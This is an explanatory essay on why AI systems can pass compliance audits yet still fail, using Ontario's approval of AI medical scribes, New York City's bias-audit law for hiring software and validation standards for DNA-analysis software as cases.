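# Compliance testing and real risk: why AI systems can pass their audits and still fail

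## What compliance testing and failure-seeking evaluation are for

Compliance testing of an artificial intelligence (AI) system aims to show that the system meets a stated requirement, which may be a law, a clause in a purchasing contract, or a standard (a published set of requirements for judging a product, process or audit). It ends in a pass, a certificate or a report on file. Failure-seeking evaluation aims to find how a system fails, and the tester is free to choose where to look. If it goes well, it produces a list of faults. Both are forms of assurance, the work of giving others justified confidence in a claim about a system or an organisation. A company can do a great deal of compliance testing, hold every required document, and still sell something dangerous, largely because the purpose of a test shapes the choice of test.

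An audit is an assessment of a system or organisation against stated criteria by someone other than the people responsible for it, but many writers use the word for almost any inspection. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a UK government body, noted the confusion in *Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (2021) and proposed two categories. "Compliance assurance" compares a system with an existing standard, and includes certification, accreditation and formal verification (mathematical proof that a system satisfies a requirement). "Risk assurance" starts from an open question about how the system works, and includes impact assessments, bias audits and red teaming, in which people attack a system to expose its weaknesses. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, instead distinguish audits from assurance. In their usage,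 an audit mainly examines what a deployed system produces and where it breaks the rules, while assurance also covers how people built the system and continues throughout its life.

The same method can belong to either family, depending on why somebody runs the test and for whom. CDEI filed bias audits under risk assurance, but New York City has since legally required users of hiring software to have a version of the bias audit, which turns it into compliance testing. This difference in purpose and audience also explains CDEI's view that compliance assurance needs an independent third party and risk assurance does not. A developer can find its own faults, but outsiders have little reason to take its word that it passed.

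### One product, tested both ways

An AI medical scribe is a program that listens to a consultation and writes the doctor's note. Ontario's procurement agency, Supply Ontario, ran a competition and approved 20 vendors from which doctors and other health professionals may now buy scribes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes the competition in unusual detail.

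Supply Ontario's procurement was a compliance exercise from start to finish. Vendors first attested that their systems met requirements such as having security controls and producing comprehensive notes. Those who attested went on to a scored stage with 530 points available and a pass mark of 371. A vendor's presence in Ontario was worth up to 159 points, while the accuracy of its notes was worth up to 20, or about 4% of the total. Supply Ontario set no minimum for any single criterion, so a vendor could score zero for accuracy, system security and controls on bias and still earn up to 437 points, enough to pass. Procurement officials read the results, and vendors that passed got a place on the list.

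Someone looking for failures would start with how a wrong note could hurt a patient. A clinician and an engineer might record consultations in which two people talk at once, the patient has a strong accent, two drugs have similar names, or a patient mentions suicidal thoughts in passing. When they found an error, they would vary the recording until they knew what caused it. They would report to the people who could fix the product or decide where not to use it, and they would count the test a success if they found a reproducible fault that nobody had known about. If they found nothing, it would be hard to tell whether the scribe was good or the testing was poor.

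Ontario did turn up findings of this sort, almost as a by-product. To score accuracy, Supply Ontario gave every vendor the same two simulated recordings and had medical professionals review the resulting notes. According to the Auditor General of Ontario, the reviewers found errors in the notes of all 20 approved vendors. Twelve systems recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Nine invented material, including referrals and blood tests that nobody had mentioned and a statement that there were "no masses found". Seventeen missed key details of the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests. The evaluators recorded these errors and the accuracy points counted toward each vendor's total, but all 20 vendors still passed.

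Those counts come from two staged conversations, so they do not give an error rate for real clinics, where a doctor is supposed to check the note before relying on it. Doctors who spoke to JMIR, a publisher of digital-health research, said that scribes are accurate when a physician reviews the output, and one geriatrician said that his got him home half an hour earlier. However, the province did not require the software to make doctors confirm that they had done the review. How much harm the approved scribes cause is unknown, and the approval that buyers saw did not settle that question.

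### Why the purpose selects the test

A vendor in a competition may lose the contract if it fails a compliance test. If it finds the same fault in private, it loses some engineering time. If nobody finds the fault, the vendor loses nothing until something goes wrong, and then the patient may bear much of the harm. So a vendor with any latitude has reason to pick the permitted tests that its product will probably pass, and to stop once it has passed. Ontario left such latitude. Vendors ran the two recordings through their systems offline and sent in the notes with a signed statement that nobody had edited them. The auditors pointed out that a vendor could have processed the recordings several times. There is no evidence that any did, but a scribe that spoils half of its notes will produce at least one clean note in five attempts 97% of the time, and the vendor can submit that note unedited.

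Compliance testing also tends to favour whatever is easy to document. Supply Ontario wanted evidence of security, such as a SOC 2 Type 2 report, in which an outside examiner describes a company's controls over data. Eleven of the 20 approved vendors supplied neither such a report nor a comparable certificate, though all declared that they kept the necessary papers. When vendors did supply reports, the evaluators checked whether the reports were on time and whether they noted exceptions, but not whether they covered controls for risks specific to AI. Vendors had to describe their processes for dealing with bias but did not have to produce any test results. This need not involve bad faith. Officials may well disagree about whether a document's contents are adequate, but they will agree on the date it came in, and a losing bidder can challenge a judgement far more easily than a date.

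The accounting scholar Michael Power saw this tendency well beyond technology. In *The Audit Society*, Power (1999) traced the growth of auditing to political demands for accountability and argued that organisations increasingly formalise their performance to make it auditable. Auditors' demands also bring their own values into the organisation, often with unintended consequences. On this account, staff begin to treat the auditable version of their work as the work itself, which does more damage than a few hours wasted on paperwork. In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, Power (2021) described how keeping an audit trail makes people inclined to keep producing accounts that an auditor can follow. He also concluded that auditing does not inherently subvert value and may add to it, a qualification that admirers of the earlier book tend to omit.

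What happens to the things that the criteria omit? The clearest treatment comes from economics. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considered a principal, say an employer, who pays an agent to do more than one task. Suppose there are two. The principal can measure effort on task 1, with some error, and cannot measure effort on task 2 at all. Pay consists of a fixed wage plus a bonus α for each unit of measured performance on task 1. Provided that the agent puts some effort into both tasks, the best bonus is

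α = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)].

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the principal of a little more effort on each task. C₁₂ is the amount by which effort on one task raises the agent's cost of further effort on the other, and C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how fast the cost of further effort on each task rises as the agent does more of that task. The agent's dislike of risk is r, and σ² is the variance of the measurement error. The numerator is the value of the measured task minus the value of the unmeasured task scaled by how strongly the two compete for the agent's effort. If they compete strongly enough, the best bonus is zero or negative, even though the measured work is worth having. Holmstrom and Milgrom illustrate this with the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, where critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and writing in favour of the narrow skills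 on the exam.

They prove a starker result for a builder who renovates a house. The owner can measure whether he finishes on time but not how careful he is, and a job done without care is worth nothing. The builder is willing to work a certain number of hours without a bonus and does not mind how he divides them between speed and care, so the owner can ask for a sensible division. Once the owner offers a bonus for punctuality, however small, the builder earns more by spending every hour on speed, so he spends none on care and the owner gets nothing of value. The best contract therefore pays a fixed wage with no bonus, even if the builder does not mind risk.

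The paper concerns pay, so it applies to AI testing only by analogy, but the fit is close. A vendor has a limited number of testing hours, the listed requirements are the measured task, the contract or certificate is the bonus, and finding faults that nobody listed corresponds to the builder's care. The worry would be misplaced if C₁₂ is negative, meaning that work on one task makes the other easier. The formula then gives a larger bonus for the measured task. For example, a vendor that must log every note to earn a certificate gains records that its engineers can search for errors. CDEI similarly suggested that outside certification may lead developers to strengthen their internal checks. Whether compliance work hinders or helps the search for failures is therefore an empirical question, and the answer may differ between regimes. Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend putting the easily measured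 tasks in one job and the rest in another, so that a strong incentive for the measured work doesn't draw effort away from the rest. For a testing budget, that would mean separate people and separate money for failure-seeking.

Goodhart's law is a looser statement of the same danger. Charles Goodhart, a British economist writing about monetary policy in the 1970s, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers use it for control. The popular version is that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target. A scribe's performance on two particular recordings may be a fair guide to its performance elsewhere until somebody's contract depends on them. Vendors can then improve on those recordings and nothing else, and the score stops being a useful guide. This can happen through cheating. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina,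 who gave her pupils the answers to a state test in 1989 to raise her own rating. It can also happen without cheating, as in their proof, where the builder is honest but the owner still ends up with a worthless job.

### What a hundred tests can show

Suppose a hospital can run 100 tests of an AI scribe that has two faults. Once in 1,000 uses, it puts the wrong patient's name on the note, a failure covered by the hospital's list of requirements. Once in 50 uses, it leaves out a drug allergy that the patient has mentioned, a failure nobody thought to list. If a fault occurs with probability p and the tests are independent, the chance that n tests all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ.

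A tester who spends all 100 tests on the listed fault, wrong names, will see no failures with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.90, so she will honestly pass the system about nine times in ten. A tester who spends the same 100 on dropped allergies will miss that fault with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.13, and so find it about 87% of the time. Over 10,000 consultations, the hospital can expect about 200 notes without the allergy and about 10 with the wrong name, but the first tester checked only for wrong names because that fault was on the list.

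The comparison favours the second tester because she happened to suspect the right thing. If she had ten suspicions, only one of them correct, and spread her tests evenly among them, she would run ten tests on allergies and find the fault only about 18% of the time. Freedom to choose where to look helps little without some knowledge of where systems of this kind fail. This is why CDEI stressed that open-ended methods depend on good judgement, which larger organisations find easier to supply. The ordinary compliance tester would also have caught the fault just as often as anyone else if allergies had been on the list.

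If all 100 tests come back clean, the result is still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 3%, or some 300 bad notes in 10,000. This limit comes from the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Medical statisticians use it when a drug trial records no case of some side effect. The limit is the failure rate p at which a clean run of n tests would still happen 5% of the time, that is, (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives p ≈ 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. To bring the limit down to one in 1,000, the hospital would need about 3,000 clean tests.

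This figure is a ceiling, and the true rate may be far lower. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can overstate the frequency of some side effects that no trial has observed. A more serious limitation is that the 3% holds only for the conditions the tester sampled and the failures she would have noticed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a "zero events" claim to check how thoroughly the researchers looked for events, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. A hundred clean notes from quiet consultations in standard English put no limit on the failure rate with a crying child in the room. The rule also needs more than about 30 tests. With only two, as in Ontario, the exact calculation gives a ceiling of 78%, so even two perfect notes would have shown very little about a vendor.

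### Measuring the wrong thing, and getting credit for it

More tests do not help if they measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what people say it measures. Supply Ontario's check on security reports had little of it, because a report can arrive on time, contain no exceptions and still leave out every control that matters for an AI system. The accuracy test had more, because the evaluators read real output for medical errors, but a scripted recording that a vendor can process without time pressure is only a stand-in for a live consultation. Low construct validity is harder to notice than a small sample, because a statistician can calculate how far to trust the results of 100 tests, but no formula can show whether those tests measured the right thing.

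Poor tests do more damage when someone publicly relies on them. Audit washing is the use of an uninformative audit to lend credibility to a system that may be inadequate. *AI System Evaluations* (2024), by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), credits the term to the legal scholars Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu, who applied it to audits with criteria so weak that they misrepresent the system. Several organisations that commented to NTIA feared both audit washing and rote checklist compliance, and the browser maker Mozilla thought audits trustworthy only where auditors have independence, enough access and the right incentives. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that current approaches to auditing AI can do active harm, with internal audits especially prone to becoming "safety-washing".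 The claim is plausible, since a buyer who sees a certificate may skip their own checks. Showing how often this happens would require comparing buyers with and without certificates.

Audits as such are not the problem, however. The Auditor General's inquiry in Ontario, which brought the evaluators' comments to light, was itself an audit by an outside office against stated criteria.

### What fixed tests offer in return

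Twelve vendors got the drug wrong and eight did not, a comparison that is possible because every vendor received the same two recordings. A tester who probed each product differently could not have made it. Kim and colleagues make the general point that one-off assessments may find similar problems but do not produce consistent expectations or comparability across systems. Despite the complaints it had collected, NTIA recommended mandatory audits for high-risk systems and preferred standardised methods that others can repeat.

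Fixed criteria also give legal certainty. A company can learn in advance what the law requires of it, and a regulator can refuse a product without having to defend a hunch. Fixed criteria can also set a minimum standard. In April 2025, National Health Service England told hospitals and clinicians to use only scribes that have been assessed for safety and compliance and are registered with the medicines regulator as Class I medical devices. Such a rule can keep out products whose makers have not done the basics, though it will not uncover a fault that nobody foresaw. The history of car crash ratings offers good evidence that a fixed test can save lives. These strengths and limits support CDEI's proposal to use compliance methods for basic problems that recur across many settings and open-ended assessment for problems particular to one setting.

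The Auditor General of Ontario recommended improving compliance testing rather than reducing it. The auditors asked for more weight on accuracy, security and bias, minimum scores for each, evidence of bias testing, and live demonstrations in place of notes that vendors prepare offline. Supply Ontario accepted four of the five recommendations addressed to it and part of the other. A minimum score that excluded any scribe that noted the wrong drug for either recording would have failed 12 of the 20 vendors.

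## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

New York City requires employers to commission a bias audit of their hiring software, but the law sets no pass mark, so employers can keep using the software whatever the result. Ontario's competition for medical scribes did have a pass mark, though a vendor could reach it with inaccurate notes.

New York City regulates hiring software through *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) and regulations that its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection adopted in 2023. They apply to software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling or similar techniques to score, rank, classify or recommend people for a job or a promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results on its website. The employer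 must also give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice that it will use the tool, and say which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. Fines run up to $500 for a first violation and from $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), the law made New York the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems.

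The auditor must not have helped build, sell or use the tool, and must not be employed by the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. However, the employer or vendor still chooses and pays the auditor. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's official FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), adds that the city does not approve auditors and that a vendor may arrange an audit of its own product.

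### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

For a tool that picks who moves forward, the auditor first works out each group's selection rate, which is the number selected divided by the number who applied. The auditor then computes

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group.

If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.40/0.50, or 0.8. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by seven racial and ethnic categories, and by combinations of the two, such as Black women. For tools that score candidates and leave the decision to the employer, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the sample median.

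US employment regulators have long used a related test, the four-fifths rule. If a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the rate for the most selected group, federal agencies generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages the group whether or not anyone intended it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces many workplace civil rights laws, calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb". The rule is unreliable for small groups. In a sample audit in New York City's regulations, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives them a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90.

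To limit this sort of noise, the regulations let an auditor leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, so bias against the smallest groups can go unreported. Wright and colleagues found that employers had omitted 20% of the ratios in their published audits for this reason, mostly for Indigenous applicants.

Local Law 144 does not adopt the four-fifths rule or any other minimum. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection says the law requires no particular action on the results, though other laws against discrimination still apply. A second sample audit in the regulations covers an imaginary tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". Three-quarters of Hispanic men score above the median, compared with a quarter of Asian women, a ratio of 0.33. The groups are small (16 men and 12 women), but an employer that posted such a table would have met the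 audit requirement and could keep using the tool.

### Who decides that the law applies

In practice, the employer determines whether the law covers its hiring software. Under the 2023 regulations, a tool is covered if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors. A firm that gives a résumé score slightly more weight than a recruiter's opinion therefore needs an audit every year, while a competitor using the same program needs none if it weights the two equally. As Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out, a hiring manager may in fact pay most attention to the software, and it is unclear how anyone outside the firm would find out.

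This makes compliance very hard to measure. In late 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search for audits and notices as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Across 391 employers, the researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit. But an employer with no audit on its website may not use such software, may have decided its software falls outside the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have an audit it prefers not to show. An outsider who finds nothing therefore cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law, which the researchers call "null compliance". They also wrote to the employers, and of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The sample leans towards firms that recruit Cornell graduates, so the rates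 may differ elsewhere in the job market.

An employer with a bad result has good reason not to publish it. The law sets no minimum ratio, so a low one does not breach it, but publishing one gives evidence to the EEOC or a rejected applicant's lawyer. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine for not publishing at $547,500 a year and note that a discrimination case can cost much more. Of the 386 impact ratios in the reports they analysed, nine were below 0.8. Yet in interviews for a companion study by Groves and colleagues (2024), people in the auditing industry said that many hiring tools, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several audit firms also said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search, and the researchers could not establish why. The pattern is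 consistent with selective publication, though the researchers do not claim to have proved it.

### What the published audits measured

The audits that employers did publish also have weaknesses. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every one they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool for one position. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had audits in the collection. An industry report claims that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, but the law will not cover all of that software, so the difference between the two percentages doesn't show how many companies broke the law.

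In this larger collection, 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is closer to the first count of nine in 386 than it looks, because a full audit contains 23 ratios, and low ones scattered at random at that rate would appear in roughly four audits in ten. The published record is still less flattering than the first count suggests. Gerchick and colleagues also found problems with the data and with the measure itself, which limit what the ratios can show about a particular employer's hiring.

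Three-quarters of the reports used historical data, which is data from real use of the tool. The regulations allow an auditor to pool such data from several employers, and an employer may rely on the pooled result if it has contributed its own records or has never used the tool before. The jobs need not be of the same type. A firm that supplies 100 records to a pool of 10,000 can therefore publish a ratio that its own applicants barely affect. Readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report. Gerchick and colleagues found identical figures in reports posted by different companies, which the pooling rules allow. They thought it likely that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had published results from the same underlying analyses of tools made by the vendor HireVue.

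Another 16% of the reports used "test data", which the regulations define only as data that is not historical. An auditor may use it when there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit, but the department has set no standard for significance or for producing the test data. Some auditors had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores are about equal across groups, whatever the real tool does, so such an audit was very unlikely to find bias. It has almost no construct validity, but the report still counts towards compliance if it explains where the data came from.

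A less obvious defect of the scoring rate is that it uses the median as the cut-off, which employers rarely do. Suppose that 100 people from each of two groups apply, and the employer interviews the 20 with the highest scores. If 50 from each group score above the median, the audit reports a ratio of 1.0. But the top 20 could contain 16 people from one group and four from the other, a ratio of 0.25 at the employer's actual cut-off. An auditor could calculate ratios at several cut-offs, but the regulations require only one.

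The city's rules also leave much to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) lists how the auditor gains access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Employers may also leave out certain periods of historical data if the summary discloses this. Some vendors and at least one auditor have nonetheless made the kind of sweeping claims that critics call audit washing. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed", including tools for which it lacked demographic data on the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit by that firm in which a tool had failed.

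### Applicants of unknown race or sex

Many applicants decline to state their race or sex. The auditor must report their number but leaves them out of the ratios, which can change the result a great deal.

Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 applicants from group A and 42 of 100 from group B. Group B's impact ratio is 0.42/0.50, or 0.84, which is above the four-fifths threshold. The tool also selects 10 of 40 applicants whose group is unknown. If all 40 belong to B, the tool has selected 52 of 140 people from that group, or about 37%, and the ratio falls to 0.74. If all 40 belong to A, that group's selection rate drops to 60 of 140, or about 43%, and the ratio rises to 0.98.

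Other divisions give more extreme results. If the 30 rejected applicants belong to B and the 10 selected ones to A, B's rate is 42 of 130, A's is 60 of 110, and the ratio is 0.59. If the rejected applicants belong to A and the selected ones to B, B has a higher rate than A. The published ratio of 0.84 is compatible with all of these divisions.

Gerchick and colleagues put limits on real audits in a similar way. Let n be the number of known applicants from a group, s the number of them whom the tool selected, and x the number of applicants whose group is unknown. If all the unknown applicants belong to this group, its true selection rate lies between two extremes, one in which the tool rejected all of them and one in which it selected them all:

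s/(n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x)/(n + x).

Dividing both limits by the selection rate of the most selected group gives the range for the impact ratio. For group B, with n = 100, s = 42 and x = 40, the selection rate is between 30% and 59%, and the impact ratio is between 0.60 and 1.17. The range would be narrower if the calculation included how many of the unknown applicants the tool selected, but the regulations do not require the auditor to report that number.

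This problem was common. Of the audits, 83% reported that race or sex was missing for some applicants, and several had more unknown applicants than known ones. Where audits gave enough information for the calculation, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case, though one group is unlikely to account for all the missing data. If the unknown applicants divide among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the share drops to 28%. The researchers doubted that real applicants divide in those proportions, but the lower figure is a useful check on the worst case.

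Even modest gaps in demographic data can affect an audit's result. In the city's first example of an audit, the tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 white applicants, so the ratio of their selection rates is 0.84. The table omits 250 people of unknown sex or race. If just 22 of them were Black applicants whom the tool rejected, and nothing else in the table changed, the ratio would fall below 0.8.

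The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection bars auditors from using software to infer an applicant's race or sex when that information is missing. This prevents one kind of error, since a surname is a poor guide to ethnicity, but it leaves applicants whose race or sex is unknown out of the calculation.

### The Comptroller's second look

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local government, published a review of the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The law firm DLA Piper, in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), reports that the Comptroller's office called the enforcement "ineffective". The city's department had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same set and found at least 17 potential problems.

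*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, gives a fuller account. They write for DCI Consulting, which conducts bias audits under the law, including the HireVue audits with the identical figures. The 17 potential violations concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. The department had largely neglected its own formal investigative procedures and had made little use of technical help from the city's Office of Technology and Innovation.

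The comparison is damning for the department's reviewers, but it has limits. The 17 were potential violations, and the department has declined to investigate them all fully, so nobody has established how many were real. The 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published audits, so the review could not catch employers that owed an audit and had posted nothing. Those employers may account for most of the non-compliance. The steps that Timko and Schmidt describe also do not include testing any of the software, so the findings do not show whether it discriminates.

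The department relied mainly on complaints, so the Comptroller's auditors also tested the complaint process. They called 311, the city's general helpline, to report problems with hiring tools. According to DLA Piper, 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Applicants who never received a notice may not know that software assessed them, so a low number of complaints would be weak evidence that employers comply.

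In reply, the department said that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to concentrate on complaints. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. As Timko and Schmidt report, it promised to train staff, track complaints, consult the technology office, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It refused to study why complaints were so few or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. The second refusal matters most because it leaves unaddressed the violations that applicants cannot see.

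The City Council has since ordered a study and a public report on how algorithmic tools and automated employment decision tools affect employees (City of New York, *Local Law 25 of 2026*, 2026). In August 2026, a Washington Legal Foundation (2026) legal note still described the Comptroller's findings as a current development that employers should watch.

### What stricter enforcement could repair

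The department responsible for the law barely enforced it, but this explains only part of the law's poor results. Gerchick and colleagues trace only a small subset of the problems they found to broken rules, and an official with a checklist could catch these violations. For example, they could not find the date on which the employer first used the tool in 86% of the audits, although the law requires it to be published. More than half of the audits contained an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate, as the regulations require. They could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023, though some of the other employers may have stopped using the tool.

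Under the regulations, the same official would have to accept an audit that pools data from other firms, measures bias at a cut-off the employer never uses, omits most applicants because their race is unknown, and reports a ratio of 0.5. Better enforcement would produce more and tidier audits of this kind.

Both causes contribute to the silence of most employers. Wright and colleagues say the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller's office concluded that the department may enforce the law proactively but rarely does. These positions are partly compatible, because Local Law 144 does not require the city to wait for a complaint but also does not expressly empower it to demand internal records. Officials could therefore have searched websites and followed up discrimination cases brought elsewhere. But because the drafters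 made coverage depend on how an employer weighs a score, it is hard without internal records to challenge a firm that says its recruiters give the software no special weight.

### The case for the law, and how to mend it

Before July 2023 the public had almost no information about bias in hiring software. It now has more than a hundred audits, which researchers have compiled into an open dataset. Gerchick and colleagues were able to find the audits' flaws because the law had made them public. More than half of the audits included unfavourable results. A federal regulator would normally see such figures only after someone had filed a complaint. Consumer Reports, which took part in the Wright study, credits the law with creating a market for independent auditors and starting efforts to work out how to regulate such tools. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using automated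 tools for jobs in New York to comply. It is uncertain whether applicants benefited, because no law requires employers to publish data on bias among their human recruiters.

Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) built software to carry out the required tests at the auditing firm Eticas. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, they write that other cities and states should better handle the data requirements, the range of people the audits include, the choice of metrics and the reliability of the data. Gerchick and colleagues make ten recommendations, including a central public archive, registration of an audit before an employer may use the tool, ratios at every cut-off, and limits that allow for missing data. They also want auditors to report how the tool treated applicants who did not state their race or sex. Wright and colleagues would require an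 audit for any tool that ranks applicants, however much weight the employer says it gives the ranking, which would remove much of the null compliance.

Requiring a minimum ratio, the obvious fix, could make matters worse on its own. An employer that had to reach 0.8 would have a stronger reason to choose a favourable period, a favourable pool or artificial data, all of which the current regulations allow. A minimum would mean more if the city first settled what data auditors must use and how they must treat the missing applicants. Employers that publish an honest low ratio also take a legal risk they could avoid by publishing nothing. They might publish more readily if the law gave them some protection from liability, which Wright and colleagues note no federal body has offered.

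## Standards for DNA-analysis software and AI management systems

New York City's regulations let an auditor make up applicants' scores with a random-number function and still produce a valid bias audit. Loose wording causes similar problems in forensic science, where specialists drafted the requirements and the results may help send someone to prison.

Probabilistic genotyping software interprets DNA samples too mixed for an analyst to untangle by hand. The makers of STRmix, one of the two leading programs, said in March 2025 that 91 American laboratories used it and that it had been used in more than 690,000 criminal cases worldwide. A laboratory has to test such a program itself before using it on real evidence, and a national standard, ASB 018, sets requirements for those tests. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examined five test reports and found that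 all five could pass as compliant while falling short of the standard's goals.

### From a mixed sample to a likelihood ratio

At each place on the chromosomes that forensic laboratories examine, a person has at most two variants, or alleles, one from each parent. A swab from a gun that several people have handled may show more than two. Three alleles could come from two people or from three, and some contributors' alleles may be missing from the sample altogether. An analyst estimates how many people contributed and enters that number into the software. The software weighs the combinations of DNA profiles that could have produced the sample, then compares two explanations. For a mixture of three people, the comparison might be

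likelihood ratio = P(data | the suspect and two unknown people) / P(data | three unknown people),

where each P is the probability of seeing this DNA data if that explanation is true. A ratio above 1 supports the suspect's presence, and a ratio below 1 counts against it. The software makes a false positive error when it gives a ratio above 1 for someone who left no DNA, and a false negative error when it gives a ratio below 1 for someone who did.

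The probability that the suspect left the DNA depends on both the likelihood ratio and the odds before the test (the prior odds), which the ratio multiplies. If the suspect is one of 10,001 people who were equally likely to have left the DNA, the prior odds are 1 to 10,000. A ratio of 1,000 raises them to 1 to 10, a probability of only about 9%. Ratios in real cases can be so large that the prior odds hardly matter, provided that the software and the analyst's inputs are sound.

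### Why courts ask about ASB 018

In US federal courts, a judge decides whether expert evidence is reliable enough for a jury to hear. The judge may consider whether anyone can test the method, how often it errs, whether other scientists have reviewed and accepted it, and whether standards govern its use. A laboratory that followed ASB 018 can cite it as a standard governing the method's use.

In *United States v. Anderson*, Brann (2023), a federal district judge, found that TrueAllele, STRmix's main rival, complied with the relevant standards and counted this in favour of admitting its DNA results. Pennsylvania police had found a gun in a bag that also held Hunter Anderson's ID, but their laboratory could not say whether DNA on the gun matched his. A private company then ran TrueAllele and got a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion. Anderson pleaded guilty but kept his right to appeal. Bove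 (2026), in *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*, upheld the ruling for a federal appeals court and wrote that determining reliability "is not a check-the-box exercise". The evidence had considerable support besides compliance. The prosecution had cited 42 validation studies, and five other programs had produced similar ratios from the same DNA profiles.

A laboratory's tests can also lead courts to exclude evidence. Jin and colleagues cite two federal cases, *Ortiz* and *Johnston*, in which courts excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the range that the laboratory had validated. A defendant can argue this only if the laboratory has set a range. According to the American Academy of Forensic Sciences' *Factsheet for ANSI/ASB Standard 018, 1st Ed., 2020*, laboratories must test enough to establish which DNA profiles the program can handle effectively.

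### Five reports against the standard's own goals

The five reports came from a public repository and all concerned versions of STRmix. New York City's medical examiner had produced two, and the Colorado Bureau of Investigation, the Palm Beach sheriff's office in Florida and the Maryland State Police one each. Jin and colleagues treat such testing as an audit of the software by the laboratory that wants to use it. They extracted every requirement in ASB 018 containing "shall", which marks a mandatory provision, and read each one as permissively as they could. Where the standard requires "sufficient" studies, for example, they accepted any test of at least two samples that captured one source of variation. On this reading, all five reports complied. They then inferred the standard's goals from its text and factsheet, and compared the reports with those goals at five stages: choosing what to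 test, setting expectations, measuring performance, judging the results and documenting the work.

The clearest gap is in what laboratories choose to test. The likelihood ratio presented in court depends on the analyst as well as the program, yet Palm Beach and Maryland gave the software the true number of contributors, which no analyst knows in a real case. New York's 2021 tests used analysts' estimates. The analysts underestimated the number for 25 of 40 five-person samples, and several false negatives followed. As an invented example, suppose the software misses a true contributor 5% of the time when it has the right number and 20% of the time when the number is too low. The miss rate in a test that supplies the right number would be 5%. If analysts underestimate as often as New York's did, the real rate would be 0.375 × 5% + 0.625 × 20%, or about 14%. New York's laboratory looks worse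 than the other two here only because its tests included the effect of analysts' errors.

Even New York did not test the whole procedure. Its 2021 report said that a trained analyst would notice certain "unintuitive" results and rerun the software with a correction, but the laboratory had not checked whether analysts do so. The quality director of Colorado's laboratory wrote that ESR, a developer of STRmix, had submitted the test summary and data files. Jin and colleagues infer that ESR may have done some or all of the testing. If so, any estimates could have come from ESR's staff rather than from the analysts who would handle Colorado's cases.

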